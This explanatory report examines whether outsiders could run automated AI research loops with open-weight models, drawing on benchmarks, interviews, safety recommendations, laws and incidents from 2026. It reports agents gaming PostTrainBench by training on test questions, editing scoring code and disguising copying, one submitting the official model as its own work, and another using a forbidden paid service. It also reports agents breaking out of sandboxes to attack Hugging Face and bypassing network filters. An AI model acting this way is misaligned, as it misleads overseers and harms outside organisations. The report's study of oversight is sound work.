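Rank and colleagues expected that raising the score from 7.5 to around 30 would be relatively easy. Base models often know the answer but write it in the wrong form or fail to stop writing, and simple training on examples fixes that. Most of the early gains that Gao and colleagues saw came from these fixes. Getting towards 50 and beyond is harder, and Rank and colleagues think it will take reinforcement learning, copying from stronger models (distillation), or new methods. The best open models have only just passed the easy part. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also got some of its lead from distillation, with a larger model as the teacher in ten of its runs. Gao and colleagues note that this is a fairly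 simple strategy that can raise a score.

A score of 36 is also unimpressive because anyone can download the official versions, which score 51.1. An outsider who spends ten hours training a base model to a lower score learns something about post-training but adds no capability that wasn't already available. In one of its March runs, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own after several failed attempts at training.

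An open model that beats the official versions would be more worrying, and closed agents have already done this in narrow cases. One brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's version, and another beat Google's version on graduate-level science questions by 33% to 31%. These comparisons favor the agents, though, because each trained for a single benchmark while Google was training a general assistant. The function-calling result also needs some caution because Rank and colleagues found the same agent training on that benchmark's test questions with three of the four base models.

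Locus comes closest to the human baseline. On the standard benchmark, Opus 5 scored 34.1 by itself and 44.7 inside Locus, a gain that came from better software alone. Clark reports that the PostTrainBench team verified the result and checked it for cheating. Each task was still limited to ten hours on one processor, so the whole benchmark used at most 280 processor-hours.

Intology also built a variant with a far larger budget, on which Locus scored 51.6 after more than 4,000 hours of H100 time. Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 on the same variant, and the open GLM-5.2 scored 42.7. Intology claims that its models beat the official release of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four base models, which Gao and colleagues put at 49.4. That margin is only about two points on one small model, and the research agent was closed. Still, GLM-5.2 finished within two points of Opus 4.8 when both had plenty of compute,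 which suggests that relying on open weights is no longer the main obstacle.

The compute is affordable. Rank and colleagues assume a price of $2.50 to $3 an hour for an H100, so one ten-hour task costs at most $30 in processor time. Running the whole benchmark with GLM-5 cost them up to $840 for processors and about $170 for the model. At the same prices, 4,000 H100 hours would cost $10,000 to $12,000. That is a significant expense for a hobbyist, but not for a small company, a research group or a moderately rich enthusiast.

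Extra hours help only if the agent can use them. Opus 4.5 gained nothing after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues gave agents 20 hours, the agents often stopped before ten. All this work is on models with four billion parameters or fewer. Improving a model as strong as the one doing the research would take much more compute, and Gao and colleagues say they have not tried having their agents train a better successor.

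### Judging the results

An agent that works overnight has to tell a real improvement from a false one, and having a scoring program doesn't guarantee that it will. PostTrainBench gives agents such a program, and many of them raised their scores by cheating. Rank and colleagues audited the runs and flagged 23 cases across five agents in which training data overlapped with the test. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark and repeated them ten times so that the small model it was training would memorise them. Kimi K2.5 copied the format and content of test problems and labelled the results "synthetic examples". In earlier trials, an agent running in OpenAI's Codex changed the scoring code.

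Closed models did this too. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, was also flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case it added suffixes to the names of test functions but changed nothing else, apparently to disguise the copying. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents may be better at finding ways around the rules.

A loop that trains on its own test will report excellent progress but produce a model that is no better. This reduces the danger from outsiders who leave the loop running, because many of them will only waste their money. But some of these runs also broke explicit instructions, which adds to the danger. One agent noted early on that it must not use a paid service to generate data, struggled for hours, and then used one anyway, probably because the restriction had dropped out of its working memory. An outsider who wasn't watching the run would not catch that.

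When the score reflects real progress, open models now seem good at deciding what to keep. Gao and colleagues measured the share of training rounds that beat the best result so far in the same run. It was 49% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 41% for GLM-5.2 and 21% for GPT-5.5. Much of the difference arises because the GPT models tend to run many tiny experiments, while the open models run fewer, larger ones. An outsider paying by the hour would probably prefer to run fewer experiments.

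### Choosing the question

Real research often starts without the goal and the measure of success that a benchmark gives an agent. In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents can do this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which two members of the team summarise in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down each paper's main research question. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then got the question, six days, and thousands of dollars in credits and compute. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings, and the original researchers reviewed the results as they would a colleague's. The team calls this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as an existing study but cannot look up the answer.

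The original authors rejected both papers without hesitation. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed course. Their own automatic reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats to the text. Both agents finished with more than half of their credits unspent and hours remaining.

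Two papers are a small sample, and AI as Normal Technology acknowledges other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team is known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive, and it recruited co-authors who disagree. Those co-authors still differ over whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions. A commenter on the post argued that many of the failings, such as poor use of time and not revisiting decisions, look like faults of the scaffold. The Locus result partly supports that objection, since better software raised an unchanged model's score by ten points.

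If frontier agents cannot do open-ended research, agents built on weaker open models very probably cannot either. Until experts have read the work, I would put little weight on an outsider's claim that a downloaded model has done such research.

This inference is limited, though, because which model is weaker depends on the task. GLM-5.2 scores lower than Opus 4.8 on most tests but matched it on PostTrainBench.

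An outsider may not need open-ended research, because a person can supply the question. Questions whose answers can be scored are also easy to collect in bulk. Gao and colleagues wrote a program that searched three years of papers from the main AI conferences, along with a public library of evaluations, and turned what it found into 281 working training tasks. AI as Normal Technology predicts fast progress on checkable problems like these, such as making models cheaper to run, but argues that this progress probably won't add up to AI systems that improve themselves across the board. If that is right, an outsider's loop can produce real but narrow gains, and the first premise holds only in a weak form.

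### How far open models lag behind

Testers can decide when to test again based on the lead time, which is the number of months between a capability appearing in the best closed models and in open-weight ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 of six to twelve months. Newer estimates are shorter. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the gap at about four months since January 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months, for cyber tasks only.

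*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), allows a similar calculation for one model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber tasks it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February.

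None of these figures measures AI research directly, but PostTrainBench gives a rough indication. About four months after Opus 4.6 came out, GLM-5.2 beat its score of 23.2, though on a later version of the test. There was hardly any gap with Opus 4.8. No open model has yet caught up with Locus on the standard benchmark, and there is no gap to measure in open-ended research because the closed agents failed too. A single lead time for AI research would therefore be misleading. If a closed model does something alarming on a particular test, it is reasonable to plan for an open model doing the same within about half a year.

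### Why a test at release can understate a model

Developers test a model before they publish it, but other people go on improving an open-weight model after its release. The capability that developers measure is therefore closer to a minimum than a final figure. Casper and colleagues warn that further training (fine-tuning) can add harmful capabilities that the original model lacked.

Reasoning is the best-known example. Once developers had learned to train models to work through a problem at length before answering, others could train existing models to do the same, often small ones and at modest cost. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, describes a three-billion-parameter model that became a strong reasoner through post-training. He warns that its developers reported the scores themselves and compared them with other models' published results instead of testing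 all the models in one set-up. Still, testing the model before post-training would have revealed little of what it could later do.

Gao and colleagues show the same effect for research ability itself. They had frontier models work through the 281 practice tasks, discarded runs that involved cheating or known mistakes or brought no improvement, and fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B on the remaining 324 sessions. Before fine-tuning, the model completed a training run in only 15 of PostTrainBench's 28 tasks. Afterwards it did so in all 28, and its score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5. A smaller, nine-billion-parameter model rose from 7.7 to 16.5. The fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B is small enough to run on a single large graphics processor.

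The cost was probably modest. Each session lasted at most five hours, and a little over half of the sampled runs survived the filters, so collecting them would have taken somewhat under 3,000 processor-hours. At the rental price above, that is less than $9,000, plus the fees for the frontier models and the fine-tuning itself. Skill in filtering the runs also mattered. On a shorter version of the benchmark, in which the official models score 100, fine-tuning on runs that passed only one of the two filters gave scores of 26 and 31, while applying both gave 53. Gao and colleagues have published their code and data, so others will not have to work out the filtering themselves.

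The fine-tuned model learned to run a certain sort of project well, but their result does not show that it became a better researcher in general. The practice tasks closely resembled the test, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. On the shorter benchmark the model scored 95 for function calling and zero for competition mathematics, because hardly any of the practice runs on hard mathematics had succeeded and it had few examples to learn from.

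A developer can make the same kind of improvement. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, says only the post-training changed. Better scaffolds and larger budgets raise the score without changing the weights.

Testers can allow for some of this by doing the fine-tuning themselves before release. According to Clark, the startup Thinking Machines did this with its open model Inkling. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests, tested them on biological, chemical and cyber tasks, and found them comparable to open models already available. Testers of AI research ability could similarly fine-tune the model on records of successful research runs, as Gao and colleagues did, give it the best public scaffold, and run PostTrainBench. A tester who skips this should assume that the score could rise by ten or twenty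 points within months.

### A checklist

These results would count as evidence that outsiders can run the loop with a given open-weight model:

- People outside the company that made it, using processors they rented, have it post-train a small model that beats the maker's official version across many benchmarks. On PostTrainBench that means a score above about 51. GLM-5.2's 42.7, with a large budget, is the nearest that any open model has come.
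- The gain holds up on new questions that the agent could not have found online, and somebody other than the agent has read its code for cheating.
- No closed model takes part in the loop by suggesting ideas, writing training data or grading the output.
- The model improves another model of roughly its own strength, or trains a successor that does better research than it does. This is the result that matters most for recursive self-improvement, and it needs the most compute.
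- Researchers who have answered an unpublished question themselves accept the model's answer to it. This is a higher bar than the premise strictly needs, since a person can choose the question.

These results show useful help with coding, and little more:

- A high score on software engineering tests.
- A faster training script for a small model, when a person chose the goal and wrote the scoring test, as with *autoresearch*.
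- A PostTrainBench score of up to about 30, most of which can come from teaching a base model to answer in the right format.
- A win over an official model on one benchmark that the agent trained for.
- An impressive result from a closed model in a special scaffold, such as Locus, until someone repeats it with open weights.
- A finished research paper that no expert in the subject has reviewed.

If a model fails every item in the first list at release, evaluators should repeat the tests a few months later with whatever fine-tuned versions and scaffolds the public has produced by then.

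## How to estimate who would run it and under what oversight

Two premises of the worst-actor argument are about people. The first is that many people have a model that can do AI research and no one can recall it. The second is that some of them will run the research loop carelessly. Nobody has measured either directly, but there is evidence about who is willing to run such loops, how much compute they have, and who would oversee them.

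### Developers who release and users who run

Developers who release a model and users who run it can each act alone, but there are far fewer developers. The open models that did best on PostTrainBench came from a handful of companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. There are too many users to count, though far fewer have the skill and hardware to run a research loop.

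Anyone with a copy of a model's closed weights can publish them, not just the developer. In early 2023 Meta shared a language model with approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. Within a week someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan.

In the first post of a forum series on open models that began in 2025, the writer argued that once the public has even one powerful open model, the risk of losing control is roughly the same as if every model of that capability were open. A user needs only one model to run the automated research loop, so if a single laboratory keeps publishing such models, restraint by the others makes little difference.

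Suppose five developers could each publish a comparable model, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one publishes is 67%. If one of them decides against it, the chance falls only to 59%. If one is determined to publish, a model will be published whatever the other four decide. The writer thought in 2025 that several companies were determined to publish, and named Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba.

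The claim is nearly right, but further releases can still add risk. Two models of similar ability may need very different hardware, and the smaller one can be run by people who could not run the larger. A particular model could also turn out to be dangerous in everybody's hands, as discussed with the hobbyists' formula. If each of five models had an independent 1% chance of this (an invented figure), the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 4.9%. Real models have similar training and probably similar dangers, so the true increase over 1% would be smaller.

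Anyone judging a planned release should first look for a substitute that the same users can already run. The developer's decision matters a great deal if there is none, but if there are several, the main thing left to estimate is what those users will do.

### What researchers expect developers to do

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and non-profits about what they expect. They invited 182 researchers and held the interviews in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

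Of the twenty participants who gave a clear view on what companies would do with a model that can meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep it for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that such systems will increasingly stay inside companies or governments.

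The most common reason for keeping a model internal, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. In ten, participants pointed out that compute is scarce and may earn more in a company's own research than in serving customers. In six, they mentioned the danger of the capability spreading. In ten, participants gave the need for revenue and investors as a reason for release. One start-up founder thought that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because laboratories have to raise billions of dollars every year.

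If the majority is right, the most capable research models will not reach the public quickly. But this is limited evidence about open weights, because a "public" release in these interviews could mean a paid service on the company's own servers, which the company can withdraw. The study also counts only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier companies, which leaves out the makers of the strongest open models on PostTrainBench. A professor from China told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money, and that people there think an intelligence explosion is years away. Companies with that outlook would have little reason to hold back a model because of its research ability.

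The sample was also not random. One person did most of the transcript coding, and the AI model Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews predate most of the models in the previous section, and opinion inside the companies seems to have moved since. According to *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies later signed a statement warning that their employers could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support international tools for pacing that work.

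### Sorting the users

Users differ in compute, motive and how carefully they would run a loop. The entries below on motive and care are rough judgements.

| Group | Compute | Likely motive | Likely care | Public evidence of willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | One or a few processors, often rented by the hour | Curiosity, status, sometimes mischief | Often none | Clear, but no count |
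| Academics | A few processors to a university cluster | Publications | Attention to valid results, less to loss of control | Clear, but no count |
| Self-improvement start-ups | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars' worth | Profit, being first | Varies by company | Strong, from the companies themselves |
| State-backed laboratories | Potentially very large | National advantage | Probably some | Indirect |
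| Criminals | Rented or stolen | Money | None for other people's safety | None for AI research |

**Hobbyists.** In April 2023 an anonymous developer created ChaosGPT from AutoGPT, an early agent program, and gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It did no serious damage, as should have been expected with the models of 2023. The 2025 forum post concludes that someone will try any possible use of AI agents, however destructive. This case supports the claim that someone will try destructive uses, but it doesn't show how common such people are, and the developer may have meant it as a stunt.

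Carelessness is easier to establish than malice, because running Karpathy's *autoresearch* unattended is the normal way to use it. There seems to be no published survey of how many people do this, or how many use an open-weight model for it.

University researchers and small laboratories publish many of the tools. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can improve on recent AI research, acknowledges in its impact statement that this ability carries risks. Its developers released it as open source so that others could measure the ability. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the paper on Sakana's AI Scientist, also warns of significant misuse and reports that the system lacks the strategic judgement to choose important research directions.

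These researchers think about cheating because it spoils their results, but they pay less attention to loss of control. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that most AI researchers don't think about the problem, and another said that raising it in academic circles can make someone look like a crackpot. Researchers who find the danger far-fetched are unlikely to take precautions against it.

The evidence is strongest for start-ups, because several have raised money specifically to automate AI research. The Next Web (2026) reported that Recursive Superintelligence, founded by former research leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, emerged from stealth in May with $650 million, fewer than 30 employees and no released product. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company calls recursive self-improvement the fastest path to superintelligence.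 In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would spend $410 million on its cloud over several years. Richard Socher, who heads the start-up, said its advantage would compound as its research loops run autonomously.

Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, described a second company, which was founded by two researchers who had left Anthropic after barely a year and plans to sell self-improving AI research to others. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, announced in December that his company, Discovery Loop, had raised $1.2 billion and run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops since its founding in August, or about 116 for each of its 43 people. Inc. Russia reports that another start-up, Noeri, has raised $110 million, which brings the total for the four companies to about $2.2 billion.

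The four differ in what they have said about oversight. Noeri's system is meant to explain each improvement it proposes and pass it to the customer's specialists for approval. Recursive says its AI experiments with how to improve itself safely, but it doesn't explain in the announcement what makes an improvement safe. Dean says Discovery Loop's own software gives it complete control over when and where experiments run, which is useful for oversight, but he describes no outside review. These statements come from companies seeking customers, staff or investors, and they don't prove good or bad practice. Start-ups this rich can also train their own models or pay for closed ones, so they are stronger evidence that people want to run the loop than that open weights are necessary for it.

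There is little evidence on whether state-backed laboratories would run automated AI research without oversight. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, but using them is very different from running an unsupervised research loop. According to the 2025 forum post, states and large laboratories would have both the money and the motive to take some basic precautions, even in a race. Researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also helped write the safety recommendations discussed below. Neither point rules out a secret project, which would leave little public evidence.

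**Criminals.** There seems to be no public case of criminals using an open model to run an AI research loop. They could obviously use a model that breaks into computers or writes convincing scams, but they need one that works now. A gang would more likely fine-tune a downloaded model for one job, or wait for the next release, than pay for open-ended research.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that nobody outside the leading laboratories can do this research in a way that matters. Current open models are too weak to improve themselves, in his view, and smaller organisations lack the compute. He discloses that he works at a company that serves open-weight models. His argument fits hobbyists and criminals well, but it is weaker against a start-up with $410 million to spend on processors.

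The compute needed for a useful attempt affects both how many people can make one and how much oversight they are under. If it takes one rented processor, the number of uncontrolled attempts will almost certainly be large. Even if only 1,000 people in the world tried the research loop with a given model, and only one in ten left it unattended (both invented figures), there would be a hundred unattended attempts. If it takes thousands of processors, perhaps only a few dozen organisations could make an attempt, and most of them have offices, investors and a cloud provider that can identify them. Many people have the file for such a model, but few can use it for research.

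A reasonable estimate for a particular model starts with the hardware that a meaningful run requires. The next step is to ask which groups can pay for that hardware, how many of their members have a reason to try, and what share would let the loop run unsupervised. The answers are currently guesses for every group except the start-ups, so the estimate should give a wide range.

### Laboratory safeguards in a stranger's hands

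*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* gives four recommendations for laboratories that automate their own research, which can serve as a standard for comparison. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government policy.

The recommendations depend on two thresholds. A laboratory reaches the lower one, automating most of its research, when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Agents reach the higher one when they can develop catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little compute and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

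"Little compute" here means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, so a model could cross the higher threshold and still be no use for this purpose to anyone without a very large data centre.

An AI agent with its own goals could plant dangerous material in training data, falsify a safety experiment or fail to report another model's harmful behaviour. The workshop therefore wants laboratory staff to inspect training data and experimental code, to understand the details themselves, and not to rely on AI systems to judge safety evidence without a strong reason to trust them.

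An outsider starts at a disadvantage because developers often publish weights without the training data. The outsider can still read what the loop changes, and Karpathy's program makes this fairly easy because the agent may edit only one file. A conscientious user can review the changes in a small run, but nothing obliges anyone to do so.

Agents might misuse compute meant for experiments to find ways past their monitors or to copy themselves elsewhere. The workshop recommends monitoring, limits on the compute each experiment may use, and a plan for restricting or shutting down agents that behave suspiciously. These measures have to work even against an agent that is trying to evade them.

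When the processors are rented, some of this oversight remains by accident, because the run stops if the customer's credit runs out or the cloud company closes the account over an unpaid bill. A spending limit restricts how much the loop can do but doesn't control what it does. When people use their own hardware, there is no provider to step in. In either case, the person who would have to notice a problem is usually the one who wanted the run, and they may be asleep while it continues.

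**Telling the government about new dangers.** The workshop was concerned that AI research could speed up so much that governments would learn of a threat too late to prepare. It noted that government testers had no way to assess models that companies used only internally. The writer of the 2025 forum post doubted that laboratories would volunteer such information. He thought Anthropic had made the strongest promises, but it had committed only to summaries about models it had already deployed.

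A hobbyist whose loop produced something alarming might not recognise it and would have no obvious official to call. But open weights have one advantage for oversight, because a government can download the model and test it without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Testing tells the government about the model's capabilities, but not how thousands of people are using it.

The workshop calls for **security against theft** strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, dishonest employees and the AI itself, because a stolen system could keep improving in the thief's hands. This safeguard can't protect weights that are already published. It could still protect whatever the loop produces, such as an improved model on the user's machine, but few people defend a home computer against state-level attackers.

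The developer can apply all four safeguards before publication, but only parts of them remain afterwards, and those depend on the user's habits and on who owns the processors.

### How much a reviewer can read

Even willing reviewers may not be able to keep up with the text that automated researchers produce. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, assumes a laboratory of 10,000 agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, which comes to about 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through about 10^8 words a day, so the agents write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If the number of agents grows with the world's supply of AI compute, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio reaches about a million after four years.

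Laboratories would therefore have to rely on AI-written summaries that leave out nearly all of the work. Lermen adds that people stop checking an automated process after it has been right a few times. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble helps for now, but models do not always reason in the text they show, and future models may reason without words. An automated overseer would itself have to be trustworthy, and building such a system is still an unsolved problem in safety research.

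The estimate probably overstates the burden. Managers don't read every draft and every thought of their staff, and a good reviewer can sample the logs and concentrate on results. Lermen's speed is also close to the fastest that current hardware achieves for one user. But even a hundredth of his figure would be a hundred times more text than the reviewers could read.

By the same arithmetic, a hobbyist running one agent has less to read than a reviewer at Lermen's laboratory, who has ten agents to follow. The hobbyist still can't keep up. At 50 tokens a second, a more ordinary speed, an agent that works for eight hours writes about 1.4 million tokens, which would take around 96 hours to read. Volume is therefore a weak reason to think that strangers will oversee their loops worse than laboratories. Better reasons are their lack of expertise and the absence of anyone else who can stop the run.

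*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also argues that the amount of AI output can overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too difficult for experts to understand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that companies may employ fewer researchers as automation spreads, causing those who remain to lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. A hobbyist who has never built a language model lacks that knowledge from the start.

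Lermen also argues that automation favours research on capabilities over research on safety. An agent can see at once from a coding or mathematics score whether a change helped, but honesty and willingness to accept correction have no comparable score. This is especially true of outsiders' loops, which keep whatever raises a score. The user could include a safety test among the scores, but would have to think of it.

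### The laboratories' own failures

Laboratory oversight failed repeatedly in 2026, so the comparison is between flawed oversight and almost none. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Field, they compromised it without any human oversight. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 joined the attack.

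The worst part is that OpenAI took until 20 July to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). The attack had run from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI reached that conclusion.

Anthropic had failures of its own. Its Claude models breached three organizations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, some of them going back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). In one case, a malicious software package that a model had published ran on 15 systems.

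Both companies then held back some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September another OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026).

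These incidents weaken the assumption that a professional laboratory has its agents under control. Even after control failed, though, someone could identify the agents, read their logs, stop the runs and call in outside investigators. If a stranger's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company would presumably still have noticed the break-in, but there might have been nobody to take those steps.

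In some ways, laboratories pose more risk than hobbyists. They have the strongest models and by far the most compute, so a failure there can do more damage than one on a home computer. The best-documented breakouts of 2026 came from closed laboratories. That may be partly because laboratories are more likely to investigate and publish such incidents, while a hobbyist whose agent misbehaved overnight might delete the files.

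Laboratory oversight may also weaken. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much research as possible to AI, which will necessarily reduce human oversight. *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* (Walsh, 2026) cites reports that AI writes 80% of the code behind Claude. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its model research under human supervision, and OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Elon Musk said of his company's Grok models that people were gradually less and less in the loop.

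Outsiders can at least examine a laboratory. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how far AI was speeding up its research. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Critics objected that Anthropic had removed too much data from the public version, and that growing spending on compute might explain the result. No one could carry out even a heavily censored study of an unknown number of private users.

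### Which laws reach a small actor

New American state laws require some of what the workshop recommended, but mainly from large companies. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models, and to have an independent audit every year. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

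Both laws apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and both impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

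An outsider's research loop uses far less computation than the threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in typical AI training, so reaching the threshold takes at least 28 million processor-hours, which cost $70 million or more at the rental prices in the previous section. Intology's Locus used 4,000 processor-hours, about one seven-thousandth of that amount.

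The start-ups are a closer case. Recursive's $410 million would cover the $70 million cost of reaching the computing threshold almost six times. But the laws count the computing behind a single model, so a company could spend the whole sum on thousands of small experiments without crossing the threshold. The $500 million test counts revenue, not investment, so a start-up that has raised $1.2 billion and sold nothing is not a large developer under either law.

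New York's law explicitly excludes most users of open models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. People who modify a model are harder to classify. Davis Polk notes that the threshold includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, so on a literal reading, someone who fine-tunes a model already above the threshold might become a frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly considered an amendment to address this, under which someone who modified a model would count as a frontier developer if they met the definition for the modified version. Even a hobbyist who counted as a frontier developer would escape the heavier duties and, in New York, the civil enforcement attached to them.

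The laws address this danger but don't cover everyone who could cause it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes severe harm from a model that evades its developer's or user's control. That could describe a hobbyist's runaway loop, but the hobbyist has no duty to prepare for it or report it.

The European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, presuming that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry systemic risk. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, points out that below the threshold the developer decides whether a model is safe to release, unless a scientific panel intervenes. He argues that such thresholds work well while dangerous models are large, expensive and easy to find, but less well as models shrink. He cites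 an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability could fall about a thousandfold in five years, though he concedes that progress in shrinking models could stall.

On paper, the state laws reach developers who publish open models. Crowell & Moring reads them as covering any developer in the world whose sufficiently large models are accessible to users in those states, including Chinese companies. Enforcement abroad is less certain. The 2025 forum post predicts that companies will move restricted work to countries without such rules, as some have done with manufacturing and risky medical treatments. It also says that controlling possession of open models would take severe penalties and intensive surveillance, which it does not advocate. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had the same worry about enforcing limits on self-improving AI.

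## How to judge how far an uncontrolled attempt could get

The fourth premise of the worst-actor argument is that an uncontrolled attempt can do harm that other people cannot undo. People who accept this premise often picture a downloaded model that improves itself overnight until nobody can stop it. Whether that could happen depends on how much easier each improvement makes the next one, and on how much compute is available to whoever runs the model. An attempt that falls short of this can still do harm, so the smaller harms need a separate estimate.

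### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes two ways a technology can improve itself. In weak recursion, the technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as Ball knows has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the leading AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. Ball opposes a ban on weak recursion, which would restrict his employer, but he wants laws that keep people in practical control of how AI companies build new models.

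An unattended loop can still be only weakly recursive. Karpathy's program can run as an uncontrolled attempt, but its agent improves a different model towards a goal that a person set, so the recursion is weak. A company could also have strong recursion while staff watched, if it let AI systems design their successors. If those staff could read only a small fraction of what the agents wrote, as Lermen expects, the company might move from weak to strong recursion without noticing.

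*From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) offers a measurable criterion. It counts a gain as recursive when a system helps build a new one that can make a similar advance with less work, or a bigger advance with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue, with each system in a chain helping to build the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that growing use of AI in research does not demonstrate such a process, and that improving one component need not make a system a better researcher.

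An evaluator could apply the criterion to an open model by having it train a successor, then giving both models the same PostTrainBench tasks and the same number of hours. If the successor did better, the evaluator would have it train a model of its own and compare those two in the same way. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an open-weight model.

Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, approaches the same problem through risk management. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. When the institute launched its work on the subject, it said there were no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should trigger closer monitoring. Its *Recursive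 Self Improvement Initiative* aims to set usable risk thresholds and to work out, with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies, what should happen when a system crosses one.

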